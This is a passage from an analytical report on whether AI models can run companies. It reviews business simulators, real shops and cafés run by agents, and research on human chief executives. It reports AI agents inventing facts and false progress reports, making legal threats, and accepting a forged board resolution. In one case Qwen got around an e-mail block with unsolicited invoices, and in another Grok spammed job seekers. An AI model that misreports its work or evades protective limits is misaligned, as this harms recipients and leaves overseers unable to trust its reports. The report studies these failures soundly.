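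But in all those markets, other fixed rules ran the rival companies. Against language models, the same chosen rules lost $47,000 on average. Eight companies now shared the customers that nine had shared before, which should have made things easier. The rules transferred well to new random events but badly to new competitors, even though the simulator's products, customers and tools stayed the same. People expect this sort of failure from a narrowly trained model.

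A policy fitted to these simulated companies was therefore competing with models that were not, so losing to it is weaker evidence against a model than it first appears. The models in CEO-Bench did miss a profitable strategy that needed no clever analysis, but a person who took over NovaMind on the first day might have missed it too. The difference in fitting could explain why Sol lost to the fitted rules in CEO-Bench but beat the less closely fitted ones in CEO Arena, though the two simulators differ in many other ways.

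A fairer test would give both sides the same practice. The researchers could let a model run NovaMind 24 times, keep its notes, and then play against the chosen rules with new random events and different customers. If the model still lost, that would be much stronger evidence that it learns poorly from experience. The researchers could also report how a typical combination of settings did, as readers can calculate from Yan and colleagues' full results.

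### Dishonest clients and dishonest agents

A simulated company's problems can come from its clients. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) put twelve models in charge of a small company that does contract work. The company starts with $200,000 and a fixed staff, and for a year the agent chooses which contracts to accept and who works on them. Finishing a contract builds the client's trust, which can cut the work needed on that client's later contracts by up to half.

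About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients. They offer attractive fees, but once the agent accepts, the simulator adds so much work that the deadline is almost impossible to meet. A missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee, or $7,000 on a $20,000 contract, plus the wages for the wasted work. The agent has to work out from its own failures which clients to avoid, and write down their names because it sees only its latest 20 turns.

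Claude Opus 4.6 did best, finishing the year with an average of $1.27 million. GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, made $1.21 million and cost one-eleventh as much to run. GPT-5.4 also exceeded $1 million, but seven of the twelve models lost money on average. Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. Half of the models accepted those clients' contracts more often than if they had chosen at random, and in two-thirds of the runs the agent's notes listed no clients to avoid.

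Most of these models never listed the bad clients in their notes, although a model can use such a list as soon as it reads it. He et al. found that use of the notes was the best predictor of success. Better note-taking might therefore improve an AI executive considerably before anyone solves continual learning. These were the leading models of spring 2026, and their successors may already take better notes.

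YC-Bench's fixed rule is much simpler than those in CEO-Bench and CEO Arena, so beating it would be weak evidence of good judgement. The rule always takes the contract with the highest fee and assigns the whole staff to it, without checking what happened the last time the company worked for that client.

The older Vending-Bench gives an agent a vending machine to run. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a year. Chen and colleagues report that Fable 5 finished with an average of about $5,700 over five runs. Its money grew fairly steadily after a difficult start, because an agent that has found good suppliers and products can keep ordering the same things. Success shows that the agent can stay organised for a year, but is little evidence of whether it could change a company's strategy.

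Agents in earlier Vending-Bench tests made legal threats, invented facts and got stuck in repetitive "meltdowns", according to He and colleagues. The benchmark's suppliers, played by a language model, can also reward empty promises. If an agent's only goal is to finish with as much money as possible, lying is a sensible strategy whenever the simulator doesn't punish it, whereas a real supplier might sue.

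Simulators with fixed rules make some of this misconduct impossible, so an agent's clean record in them is only weak evidence of honesty. The companies in CEO Arena, for example, can't send one another messages, so they can't agree to fix prices. Yan and colleagues noticed that Doubao tended to follow DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices and sometimes undercut them, but ordinary competitors do that too. To find out whether an AI executive is honest, researchers would have to give it chances to cheat and count any harm against its score. CEO Arena's score leaves out harm to consumers and the rest of society.

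### No people to compare with

Chen and colleagues report no human score for CEO-Bench, CEO Arena had no human participants, and He and colleagues compare their agents with the rule that takes the highest fee. So these results can't show whether Fable 5 or Astra is better than a person at the same task. A later section describes a 2024 simulation that is more useful for this comparison because people and a model played the same chief executive's game.

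A human baseline for CEO-Bench would be expensive but seems feasible. The researchers could recruit experienced founders and business students, give them the same database and let them use ordinary software. The hardest decision would be how much help to allow. NovaMind's agent has to write its own database queries and loses its conversation every week, while a real chief executive can ask an analyst and remember last month. If people worked under the agent's conditions, the test would be very unlike their real job, but giving them a team would make it harder to tell whether they or the agent had done better.

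### What the simulators leave out

NovaMind has no employees the agent can talk to. The agent sets a development budget, and the product improves according to a formula in which each extra dollar adds less than the one before. YC-Bench has employees, but the agent can't hire or fire them, and it can look up exactly how productive each one is at every kind of work. They get a pay rise after each contract they complete, and they never hide mistakes or resign because a colleague got the credit.

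The agent also answers to nobody. Its instructions set a goal that stays the same for the whole run, whereas a company's directors can disagree about the goal, change it or dismiss the chief executive. Owners can also help a company, but NovaMind can't raise more money. An agent that makes a sound investment and runs short of cash for a week goes bankrupt, whereas a real founder might have persuaded an investor to wait. This could make the models look worse than they would in a real company. CEO Arena also leaves out financing.

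These simulations mostly omit legal duties. Chen and colleagues left out compliance and security to keep each run affordable, and CEO Arena doesn't simulate regulation. An agent can therefore do well without checking whether its advertising is truthful or whether it is allowed to use customers' records to charge some of them more.

Some of these simulators include trust, but only as a number that rises and falls by rule. In YC-Bench, a client trusts the company more each time it finishes a contract, whereas a real client might trust it less after learning that it finished on time by neglecting another client. Similarly, a finance director who catches the chief executive lying may doubt everything she says afterwards, even if the quarterly results are good.

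In the simulators, an agent also can't choose what its company sells. It can make NovaMind's product better, cheaper or more reliable, but can't turn it into something else, because Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to judge such a change. That rules out the kind of original business Byrnes had in mind.

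## Real businesses run by models

In a real business, customers lie, employees turn up late and a careless promise can break the law. Simulators leave out most of these problems. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, let a model run a shop to see how it would handle them.

### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first attempt, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed to Claudius as the wholesaler, so some of the business was simulated.

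Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes, which employees had started ordering for fun, for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Claudius also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. So it could follow the argument against the discount but failed to act on it consistently. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too eager to please. If so, this is a case of negative transfer, because a habit rewarded in chatbot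 training lost the shop money.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered this behavior, which could not have appeared in a simulator that accepts only prices and budgets.

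### Why a manager helped less than a checklist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Anthropic had not trained a model to be a shopkeeper. The improvement came from some mix of better general models, better tools and clearer instructions, and perhaps from customers tiring of haggling.

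Claudius also got a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, whose title was CEO. Cash set targets, such as making no sales at a loss, and Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

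Replacing discounts with refunds was a bad trade for the shop. If a customer is unhappy about a $10 item, a 20% discount costs the shop $2, whereas a full refund costs it $10. Anthropic had introduced Cash partly to stop indiscriminate discounts and giveaways, and those did become rarer, but a refund can look like good customer service. Cash was also the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so Cash's approval was a weak check on Claudius's decisions. On some nights the two agents drifted into exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

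Anthropic found that procedures helped much more. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Its inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and Claudius could collect payment before placing an order.

The likely reason is that a procedure gives the model a fact when it needs it. If the screen shows that a cube cost $80, the model can see that selling it for $60 would lose money, even if it didn't suspect a mistake. A manager built from the same model adds another opinion but no new facts. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Anthropic changed many things over the same months and did not test them separately.

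Procedures also cover only the mistakes someone has foreseen. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

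Anthropic then gave the system to Wall Street Journal reporters and invited them to break it. In the Journal's account, republished by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that it had bought for "marketing purposes". A passage quoted on Hacker News describes a forged document in which the company's board suspended Cash's authority and all profit-making. Cash discussed it with Claudius and gave in, and everything became free. A human chief executive would probably have called a director to check the document. Because the reporters were trying to cause trouble, the test is evidence about resistance to fraud, not about ordinary trading.

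### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs' next businesses had rent to pay and people to manage. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. According to SFist (2026), Luna initially ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was told to create a shop for less than $100,000 and turn a profit. It got the shop ready but did not schedule any staff for opening day. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna predicted it would be profitable within three months, which the founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, thought unlikely. The shop did not become profitable in that time.

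Luna was a very lenient boss. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna never objected. It also posted one employee's salary in a public Slack channel. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Luna charged customers $48 for a history book that normally costs $25.

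The two outlets disagree about how much Luna has lost. Entrepreneur reports that the shop was down $62,000 after four months, while etailment reports that just over $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left after five, a loss of just under $40,000. One of them may have confused the money lost with the money remaining. Etailment's loss looks too low to include every cost. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months, and etailment puts the bill for running the model at about $20,000, roughly the same as the shop's revenue. A loss of about $40,000 on $20,000 of revenue means the shop spent about $60,000, which leaves only about $2,500 for stock, furnishings and the wages of three people. If etailment's figures are right, Andon Labs is probably paying some of these costs separately.

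The Stockholm café, run by an agent called Mona, opened in the same month. According to Fortune, Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. Mona was much worse at ordering food. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays Andon Labs' account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches.

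In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its budget of just over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-off opening costs, so a low balance was normal for a new café at that stage. Its finances did not improve much. While running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mona spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*. That shortfall is larger than the original budget, so Andon Labs presumably put in more money. It then switched Mona to GPT-5.5, which managed costs more carefully and cut orders.

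*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Careful ordering can't save a café with so few customers. Somebody would have to work out why people don't come, and perhaps change what the café sells or close it. Backlund has similarly said that Luna can do each task a shop requires but may lack something more strategic. His view fits the training experiments in which models learned separate skills but could not combine them.

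### Seven models and no customers

Bottleneck Labs, another company that studies agents, gave its models much more freedom but much less time. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model spent 24 hours running a phone app that had 61 users. It had $350, its own computer and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It gained five users and no revenue. The headline gives a loss of $447, but the balances listed fell by only $99.50. The rest may be the cost of running the model.

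The agent spent that $99.50 on 50 people from a user-testing service and encouraged them to pay for the app, in effect buying its own customers. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. It also sent a great many unwanted emails.

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and up to 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 e-mails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their sites. Their only revenue was $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 had paid itself. Running the models cost about $2,800.

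Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered to check publicly available software for faults. It sent free reports to strangers until its e-mail providers blocked it, then turned to the payment company Stripe, which e-mails anyone who is billed through it. It sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work that nobody had ordered. Its recorded reasoning raised the possibility that this was too aggressive but concluded that it was a legitimate way to sell. Grok collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from a public forum and advertised a CV-writing service to them so persistently that one started a thread to complain. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

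The company was reporting on its own experiment, and lurid results attract readers, but it also published full records of what the agents did that outsiders can check. The misconduct therefore seems well documented. The lack of revenue is much less informative, because a competent founder might easily sell nothing in her first three days. In the simulator CEO-Bench, the most successful run of any model began with a month of losses. An instruction to make money "starting now" discourages that kind of patience and may have encouraged the spam.

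### Agents that report work nobody did

In 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a small software company, with AI agents as its staff and executives. He wrote in Wired that the agent acting as chief technology officer phoned him to say that user tests were finished and the mobile app was faster, but it had invented both claims. The agents relied on a written record of what they had said and done, so an invented achievement could become part of that record. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up the money he had paid for their services.

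HurumoAI produced a working prototype, but with a lot of human direction. For example, meetings became more productive once software limited how many times each agent could speak. As with Claudius, a simple restriction helped more than giving the agents more senior job titles.

False reports matter more in a company made up of agents than in a shop run from an office fridge. A chief executive depends on what other people tell her, so if an AI chief executive's AI subordinates invented results, even its well-reasoned decisions would rest on false information. Andon Labs had seen similar inventions, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). GPT-5 described in detail a tool for filling Amazon shopping baskets that it did not have, and a smaller model named four members of a pricing team that did not exist.

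### Who really decided

Some companies have named an AI chief executive but given it little of the job. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon made a "virtual humanoid" called Tang Yu the rotating CEO of a subsidiary, and the rum maker Dictador named a robot called Mika as CEO, though people still made the company's major decisions. Such appointments are evidence about marketing, and would test an AI's ability only if its decisions took effect by default and outsiders knew how often people intervened.

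Luna and Mona come much closer to this, though press coverage can overstate their role. ynet reports that Mona signed the café's lease, but PYMNTS reports that Andon Labs signed it and then handed the café over. Luna told Sherwood News that "de facto CEO" was a fair description of its role, but also mentioned that a board of advisers at Andon Labs helped with certain things.

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had become, as far as the company knew, the first AI boss to fire a human. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. People at the company reminded Luna of the policy and asked it to look at his record again. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people carried it out. Pirate Wires visited the shop and confirmed the firing with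 the employee. But it was people who noticed that there was a problem to deal with, which was the hardest part of the decision. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs.

Skyfall AI went further in July 2026, announcing a plan to buy a company and put an AI in charge. The plan is not evidence that an AI could do the job. If the purchase goes ahead, it could be more informative than a new shop, because the company's results under the AI can be compared with its past accounts.

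### Bad judgement and locked doors

Some of these failures would have happened to anybody in the agent's position. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pay for its testers with a virtual card, but the bank's card-issuing system was broken, which Bottleneck Labs had missed. Login errors kept it from advertising through Apple and Meta, and it could not get past the checks that websites use to block bots. Mona could not get a BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to sign contracts and deal with the authorities. Luna's employees legally work for Andon Labs. The law gives a chief executive duties and powers that no model can hold, however good its judgement.

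This helps to explain why Sol could make millions in its best run of CEO-Bench and then earn nothing in the real world. It could buy advertising with a single command in the simulator, but with a real app it spent much of the day looking for any way to reach customers. The companies that use these models can fix problems like a broken card system, which better models won't solve.

When a restriction blocks an agent, what it does next still depends on its judgement. Sol asked the founder for permission to recommend its digestive-health app on a forum for patients. When an automated check stopped it from posting, it asked him to post on its behalf, and he agreed. Qwen treated the limit on its e-mails as a technical problem and got around it with invoices. The limit exists to protect people from the kind of messages Qwen was sending, and a sensible manager would have taken the block as a reason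 to stop.

The eggs, the overpriced book and the endless discounts had nothing to do with access. Luna's forgotten policy is harder to classify. A better note-keeping system might have retrieved the policy after the first few late arrivals, but a good manager would hardly need a written policy to notice that someone was late for three shifts in four.

### What a few shops can show

Running a real business is a good way to find failures that nobody thought to test for. One case proves that a model can accept a forged board resolution or invoice strangers. Measuring how often such failures happen takes many more cases, and these experiments cover only a few small businesses and several different models. The models behind Claudius and Luna have also changed, so a later success might be due to the newer model, better tools or the experience stored in its notes.

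None of the businesses had a control group. A person who took over Luna's shop, with $7,500 of rent a month and a stock of candles and tungsten cubes, might lose money too. Luna was responsible for choosing the stock, but Andon Labs chose the premises. The customers were also unusual. Some came to Luna's shop because an AI ran it, which would increase sales at first. Employees around the office machines tried to trick the agents every day, which made the agents' results worse.

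Most of the information comes from companies that choose which episodes to publish, and a story about exploding eggs gets more attention than a month of correct invoices. Early success also gets coverage. PYMNTS ran the headline "Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed" in May, about a month after the café opened.

Human help distorts the results in the other direction, because a business's accounts don't include a bankruptcy that the help prevented. In its 2025 safety report, Andon Labs states that none of its agents on seven vending machines had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by its staff. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 with that credit. It also agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for a dollar. When questioned about whether the business could afford this, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance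 and cancelled the orders.

Luna has also needed Andon Labs to step in several times because it overlooked employment law, according to etailment. One employee told the New York Times that she has to "boss the boss" more than usual. The shop's profit or loss doesn't reflect how much Luna relies on this help.

Andon Labs, or somebody with more money, could run a better experiment by leasing a dozen similar shops and randomly assigning half to human managers and half to a model, with the same budget and staff. The organisers would publish every instance of help they gave either group and charge its cost to the shop. After two or three years, the results would still cover only small shops, not large companies, but they would include a comparison with human managers, whom the models are supposed to outperform.

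## How people come to the CEO's job, and how well they do it

The executives a model would have to outperform spend most of their working time with other people. In *How CEOs Manage Time*, Porter and Nohria followed 27 chief executives, most of them at public companies. Their companies' annual revenue averaged $13.1 billion. Each executive's assistant logged the executive's activities in 15-minute blocks, day and night. The logs cover nearly 60,000 hours, or about three months per person.

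These executives worked 9.7 hours on an average weekday and attended 37 meetings a week, which took up 72% of their working time, according to Associations Now (2018). They spent 43% of their time on priorities they had set for the quarter, 36% reacting to events, and 11% on routine duties such as board meetings, according to Fortune China (2018).

### Deciding and the rest of the job

Suppose a carmaker's engineers find that an ignition switch can fail while the car is moving. The chief executive has to *decide* whether to recall the cars. She *negotiates* with the supplier over who pays, and *motivates* the engineers who kept quiet about this fault to report the next one. She *represents* the company to regulators and angry customers. She *bears responsibility*, since the board can dismiss her if the recall comes too late.

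A model could plausibly make better decisions, because it could read every warranty claim. But the most useful evidence might be something an engineer would say only in private to a person he trusted. Porter and Nohria say executives need so many meetings partly to gather information, win support and give direction. A model that only made the decisions would depend on whoever held those meetings.

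Better training can't make a model able to bear responsibility, because bearing responsibility isn't a skill. Directors could take responsibility for the model's decisions, but they would then have good reason to check those decisions themselves, so people would again be doing some of the work.

Executives also do the job in different ways. *CEO behavior and firm performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) collected diaries from 1,114 chief executives in six countries and used an algorithm to sort the executives into two types by behaviour. "Leaders" hold meetings with several senior executives from different parts of the company, while "managers" more often meet people one at a time, particularly people from production. Firms that hired leaders did better on average, but the difference took three years to appear.

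Bandiera and colleagues attribute the difference to poor matches between executives and firms, and don't conclude that every firm needs a leader. A prepublication version of *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* estimated that 17% of the executives were in the wrong kind of firm. A model might have an advantage here if it could change its style on instruction, but someone would still have to know which style the company needed.

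### Whether narrow training carries over in people

Psychologists call it *near transfer* when practising one task helps people with a very similar task, and *far transfer* when it helps them with a task that has little in common with the first. Learning analytic geometry helps with calculus, but learning Latin does not seem to help with mathematics.

Far transfer is rare in people too. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues) pooled earlier meta-analyses of experiments on whether practising chess, music, video games or working memory (holding information in mind while using it) improves other abilities. Practice improved the practised task and similar ones, but hardly anything else. *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet) covered 50 studies of a commercial memory programme and found effects close to zero on intelligence,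 attention, language and mathematics.

How much training helps with another task seems to depend on how similar the two are. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children* combined 41 studies with 2,375 children. Memory training produced small to medium gains on memory tests, with larger gains on tests that more closely resembled the training.

Researchers still disagree about whether musical training improves other skills. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed Sala and Gobet's data and found a significant benefit where they had reported none. According to the paper, they left out near-transfer results for some groups of studies but not for others. It still describes far transfer as rare.

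These findings weaken the case that people generalise much better than models, at least from narrow training. One language model got better at graduate-level science after practising the number game Countdown, while learning chess appears to help children less with other subjects. The comparison slightly favours the model, though, because it probably had more unused knowledge for the practice to draw out.

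Chief executives, however, spend decades learning about business, whereas the studies test programmes that aim to raise general mental ability, which is how *Cognitive Training* defines the term. *Experience Matters?* (Hamori and Koyuncu, 2015) examines the careers of 501 people who were running S&P 500 companies in 2005. They were 56 on average and had been in the job for about seven years, so they were typically about 49 when they got it. Three-quarters had already worked at the company for at least a year. They had usually started out in operations, finance or sales. Even Jeff Bezos worked in finance for several years before he founded Amazon.

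In a career like this, each job is a near transfer from the last. A sales manager who takes over a regional office already understands its customers, and her boss can correct her while she learns about its budget. If she does well, she gets a division. A developer could do the same with a model, giving it one team's budget, then a department's, and more authority as it improved. Andon Labs instead put its agents in charge of a whole shop or café from the start.

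Executives also keep learning on the job. This may partly explain the three-year delay in Bandiera and colleagues' study, but a company would need time to respond even to an executive who had nothing left to learn.

### Many gifted people never get the job

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, looked for executive ability much earlier in life, in the tests Sweden once gave nearly all men at 18 for military service. They linked the results for 1.3 million men to company records from 2004 to 2010, by which time about 26,000 of the men had run a company.

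The recruits took tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. A psychologist also interviewed each recruit and gave him a single score for qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of the men on the cognitive tests and 92% in the interview. He was also taller than 74% of them.

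When Adams and colleagues weighted the three traits by how well each predicted becoming a chief executive, the interview counted for 58%, cognitive ability for 31% and height for 12%. An extra centimetre of height counted about as much as an extra point of IQ, which suggests that the people making the appointments were not judging ability alone. The weights are also a reason not to choose a model for its scores on reasoning tests, since cognitive ability, the comparable human trait, counted for less than a third.

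The median large-company chief executive scored in the top 5% on the combined measure, but more than 60,000 other men scored higher. About 18,000 of those men had gone into management, which is over 100 times the number of large-company chief executives.

The successful ones may have had other abilities that no test at 18 could detect, or perhaps thousands of managers could have done the job about as well. The study can't settle this because it mainly shows who was appointed, and the traits explained little about how executives ran their companies. It also includes no women.

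### Whether having been a CEO helps

The closest thing to training for a chief executive's job is having been chief executive of another company. Of the 501 executives Hamori and Koyuncu studied, 98 had that experience. The researchers measured each company's profits relative to its assets and to its sales, compared them with its industry's, and averaged the results over the three years after the appointment. They accounted for the company's earlier performance, its size and whether the executive came from outside.

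The table compares the experienced executives with first-time ones. The differences are in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread.

| Earlier experience as CEO | Number of executives (approximate) | Difference from first-time CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 98 | −0.21 |
| Moved directly from the earlier job | 57 | −0.29 |
| Held another job in between | 41 | −0.13 |
| Company of similar size | 30 | −0.54 |
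| Company of different size | 68 | −0.09 |
| Same industry | 79 | −0.23 |
| Different industry | 19 | −0.13 |

Every difference is negative, and the executives whose earlier job looked most like the new one did worst. Hamori and Koyuncu call this negative transfer. An executive who rescued one company by selling its weakest division may mistakenly sell a division at the next one too, and this mistake is easier to make when the companies look alike on the surface.

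The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The overall difference was only marginally significant. When the researchers compared experienced executives with one another, only the difference between similar and different company sizes held up, and it rests on about 30 people. Boards might also give experienced executives the harder jobs. The companies that hired them had not been performing worse or carrying more debt, but directors sometimes expect trouble before it shows in the accounts. If a new chief executive takes three years to make a difference, as Bandiera and colleagues found, the study's measurements ended at about the time the differences should have begun.

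*Does experience matter?*, an earlier study by Hamori and Koyuncu, also suggests that experience as a chief executive can hurt performance in the next such job. In it, companies that hired former chief executives had lower returns on assets and more debt three years later, although their share prices did better. Research on other jobs is mixed. In some studies, entrepreneurs did better if they had founded a company before, while stock analysts did worse after moving to a new employer.

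If the negative results are right, skill at running one company does not transfer reliably even to running another. Skill learned in simulated companies might not transfer either, because a model can come to rely on features of its training environment, as the agents trained in BabyAI came to rely on a list of permitted actions.

### How much difference a chief executive makes

Researchers have spent decades trying to measure how much of a company's performance is due to its chief executive. Their usual method is *variance decomposition*, which divides the variation in performance among possible causes. They take each company's return on assets, its annual profit as a percentage of what it owns, and calculate how much of the variation matches the calendar year, then the industry, then the company itself. They call the share that then matches changes of chief executive the *CEO effect*. In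 one typical study, the year accounted for 3.6% of the variation, the industry for 11.8%, the company for 19.1% and the chief executive for 13.4%, which left just over half unexplained.

Suppose a company usually earns 6%, but averages 9% under one chief executive and 3% under the next. The method attributes both differences to the chief executives, whatever caused them.

In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza tested the method on the 1993–2012 results of the 1,500 largest American firms (sample described in Carrier Management, 2015). He first measured a CEO effect of 17.7%. Then he replaced all the companies' results with random numbers and measured again. The effect should have disappeared, but it was 13.3%. He concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% of the variation in performance could clearly be distinguished from chance.

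Random numbers produce a false effect because an executive's few years of results rarely average out exactly. The size of this effect can be predicted from the numbers of executives, companies and annual results. Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, rebuilt the data with 3,627 chief executives, 1,399 companies and 20,348 annual results. The method therefore fits 2,228 more executives than companies. Dividing 2,228 by 20,348 gives about 11%, which is also the effect they found in random numbers.

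Quigley and Graffin argue that Fitza subtracted too much. Adjusted R-squared, a standard correction for the number of things fitted, reduces the effect in random numbers to zero but the effect in real results only from 18.0% to 13.0%. The real effect shrinks less because only about half the variation in real results is noise. Quigley and Graffin also used *multilevel modelling*, which groups executives within companies and companies within industries, and found an effect of 21.8% in the real results and 0.1% in the random numbers.

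Quigley and Graffin seem right about the subtraction, but they concede that their method can't detect luck that lasts for a whole tenure. Mary Barra, for example, inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. They expect such luck to cancel out over many executives, since it makes some look better than they are and others look worse.

Luck that is unrelated to ability doesn't cancel out in a measure of variation, because it spreads executives' results further apart. If the variance due to ability is 9 and the variance due to luck is 4, the total is 13, and the method attributes all of it to the executives. Luck would cancel out only if it favoured the weaker executives.

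Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use. Quigley et al. (2021) see growing evidence that the effect is large and varies between countries. The true figure is probably between the two sides' estimates, because lasting luck is real but nobody has measured how much there is.

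Part of a chief executive's effect also comes from choosing colleagues. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle (2019) studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other senior managers, and found that the other managers mattered, though less than the chief executive. The managers whom a new chief executive appointed had a large effect. CEO-Bench doesn't test skill at choosing colleagues.

Even if chief executives account for only a small share of the variation in profitability, a good one can be worth a lot of money. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel results, the variance due to chief executives is 13.7, which is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. At a company with $10 billion in assets, an executive that far above average would add $370 million a year to profits. If chief executives account for only 3.9% of the variation, the figure is still about $160 million, nearly ten times the median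 pay of an S&P 500 chief executive.

### Telling a good executive from a lucky one

We can use the same results to estimate how long a board would need to recognise such an executive. Suppose the directors know what the company would normally earn, and she truly adds 3.7 points a year. Quigley and Graffin put the unexplained yearly variance at 32.0, so luck typically moves a single year's result by about 5.7 points. Over *n* years, luck typically moves the average result by about 5.7 ÷ √*n* points.

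A common standard is that an executive of exactly average ability should have only a one in twenty chance of looking this unusual, whether good or bad. To meet it, a good executive's lead must be about twice the typical effect of luck, which takes nine years, slightly longer than the average tenure. Even then she has only an even chance of passing, because her luck will be worse than average half the time. An 80% chance takes about 18 years. With Fitza's lower estimate of the CEO effect, a good executive adds only 1.6 points, and an even chance of passing takes about 50 years.

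Boards can't wait that long, but they can discount what they see:

share of the lead to credit to the executive = CEO variance ÷ (CEO variance + yearly variance ÷ years)

After three years, this share is 56% with Quigley and Graffin's figures, so if the company has earned 6 points more than expected, the best estimate of the CEO's contribution is about 3.4 points. With the smaller CEO effect, it is about 1.1 points. Directors also tend to hear about the most successful executives, who may have been lucky. Among 500 executives of exactly average ability, luck alone would make about a dozen look outstanding on the nine-year test.

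The same calculation applies to a model. If it ran one company for a year, a profit would be very weak evidence that it was a good chief executive, and a loss would be weak evidence that it was a bad one.

Running copies of the model at many companies would supply more results and average out luck that lasts a whole tenure at one company, but not luck that all the copies shared. If they all borrowed heavily just before interest rates rose, their results would reflect little more than one bad decision.

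Comparing the model with people takes more companies, because human executives differ from one another. With the same variances, if the model is 3.7 points better than the average human executive, an experiment would need about 20 companies run by the model and 20 run by people, for three years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The developer would also have to leave the model unchanged throughout, though it would probably release several better models in that time.

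## Contests between models and people at parts of the job

Comparing a model with human chief executives would take dozens of companies and several years. Researchers get results much sooner by giving models and people the same small part of the job, such as ordering stock or persuading a sceptic. Unless stated otherwise, the researchers did not train the models for these tasks, though the models' developers may have trained them on similar ones.

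### Running a company in a game

The best-known contest, held between February and July 2024, was a simulation of the car industry based on real data about prices, sales and shocks such as the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), 344 people and OpenAI's GPT-4o each played a chief executive. The people were students at Asian universities and managers at a South Asian bank. Players tried to make their company as valuable as possible and to last as long as possible before a virtual board dismissed them.

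Vlamis reports in *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment* that GPT-4o did better than people on most measures, including profit, pricing and product design. Hamza Mudassir, one of the researchers, said that people let their own taste in cars influence their designs, while the model identified what customers wanted. But GPT-4o had pushed hard for short-term growth, and when the pandemic hit the simulated market, the model adapted badly and the board dismissed it.

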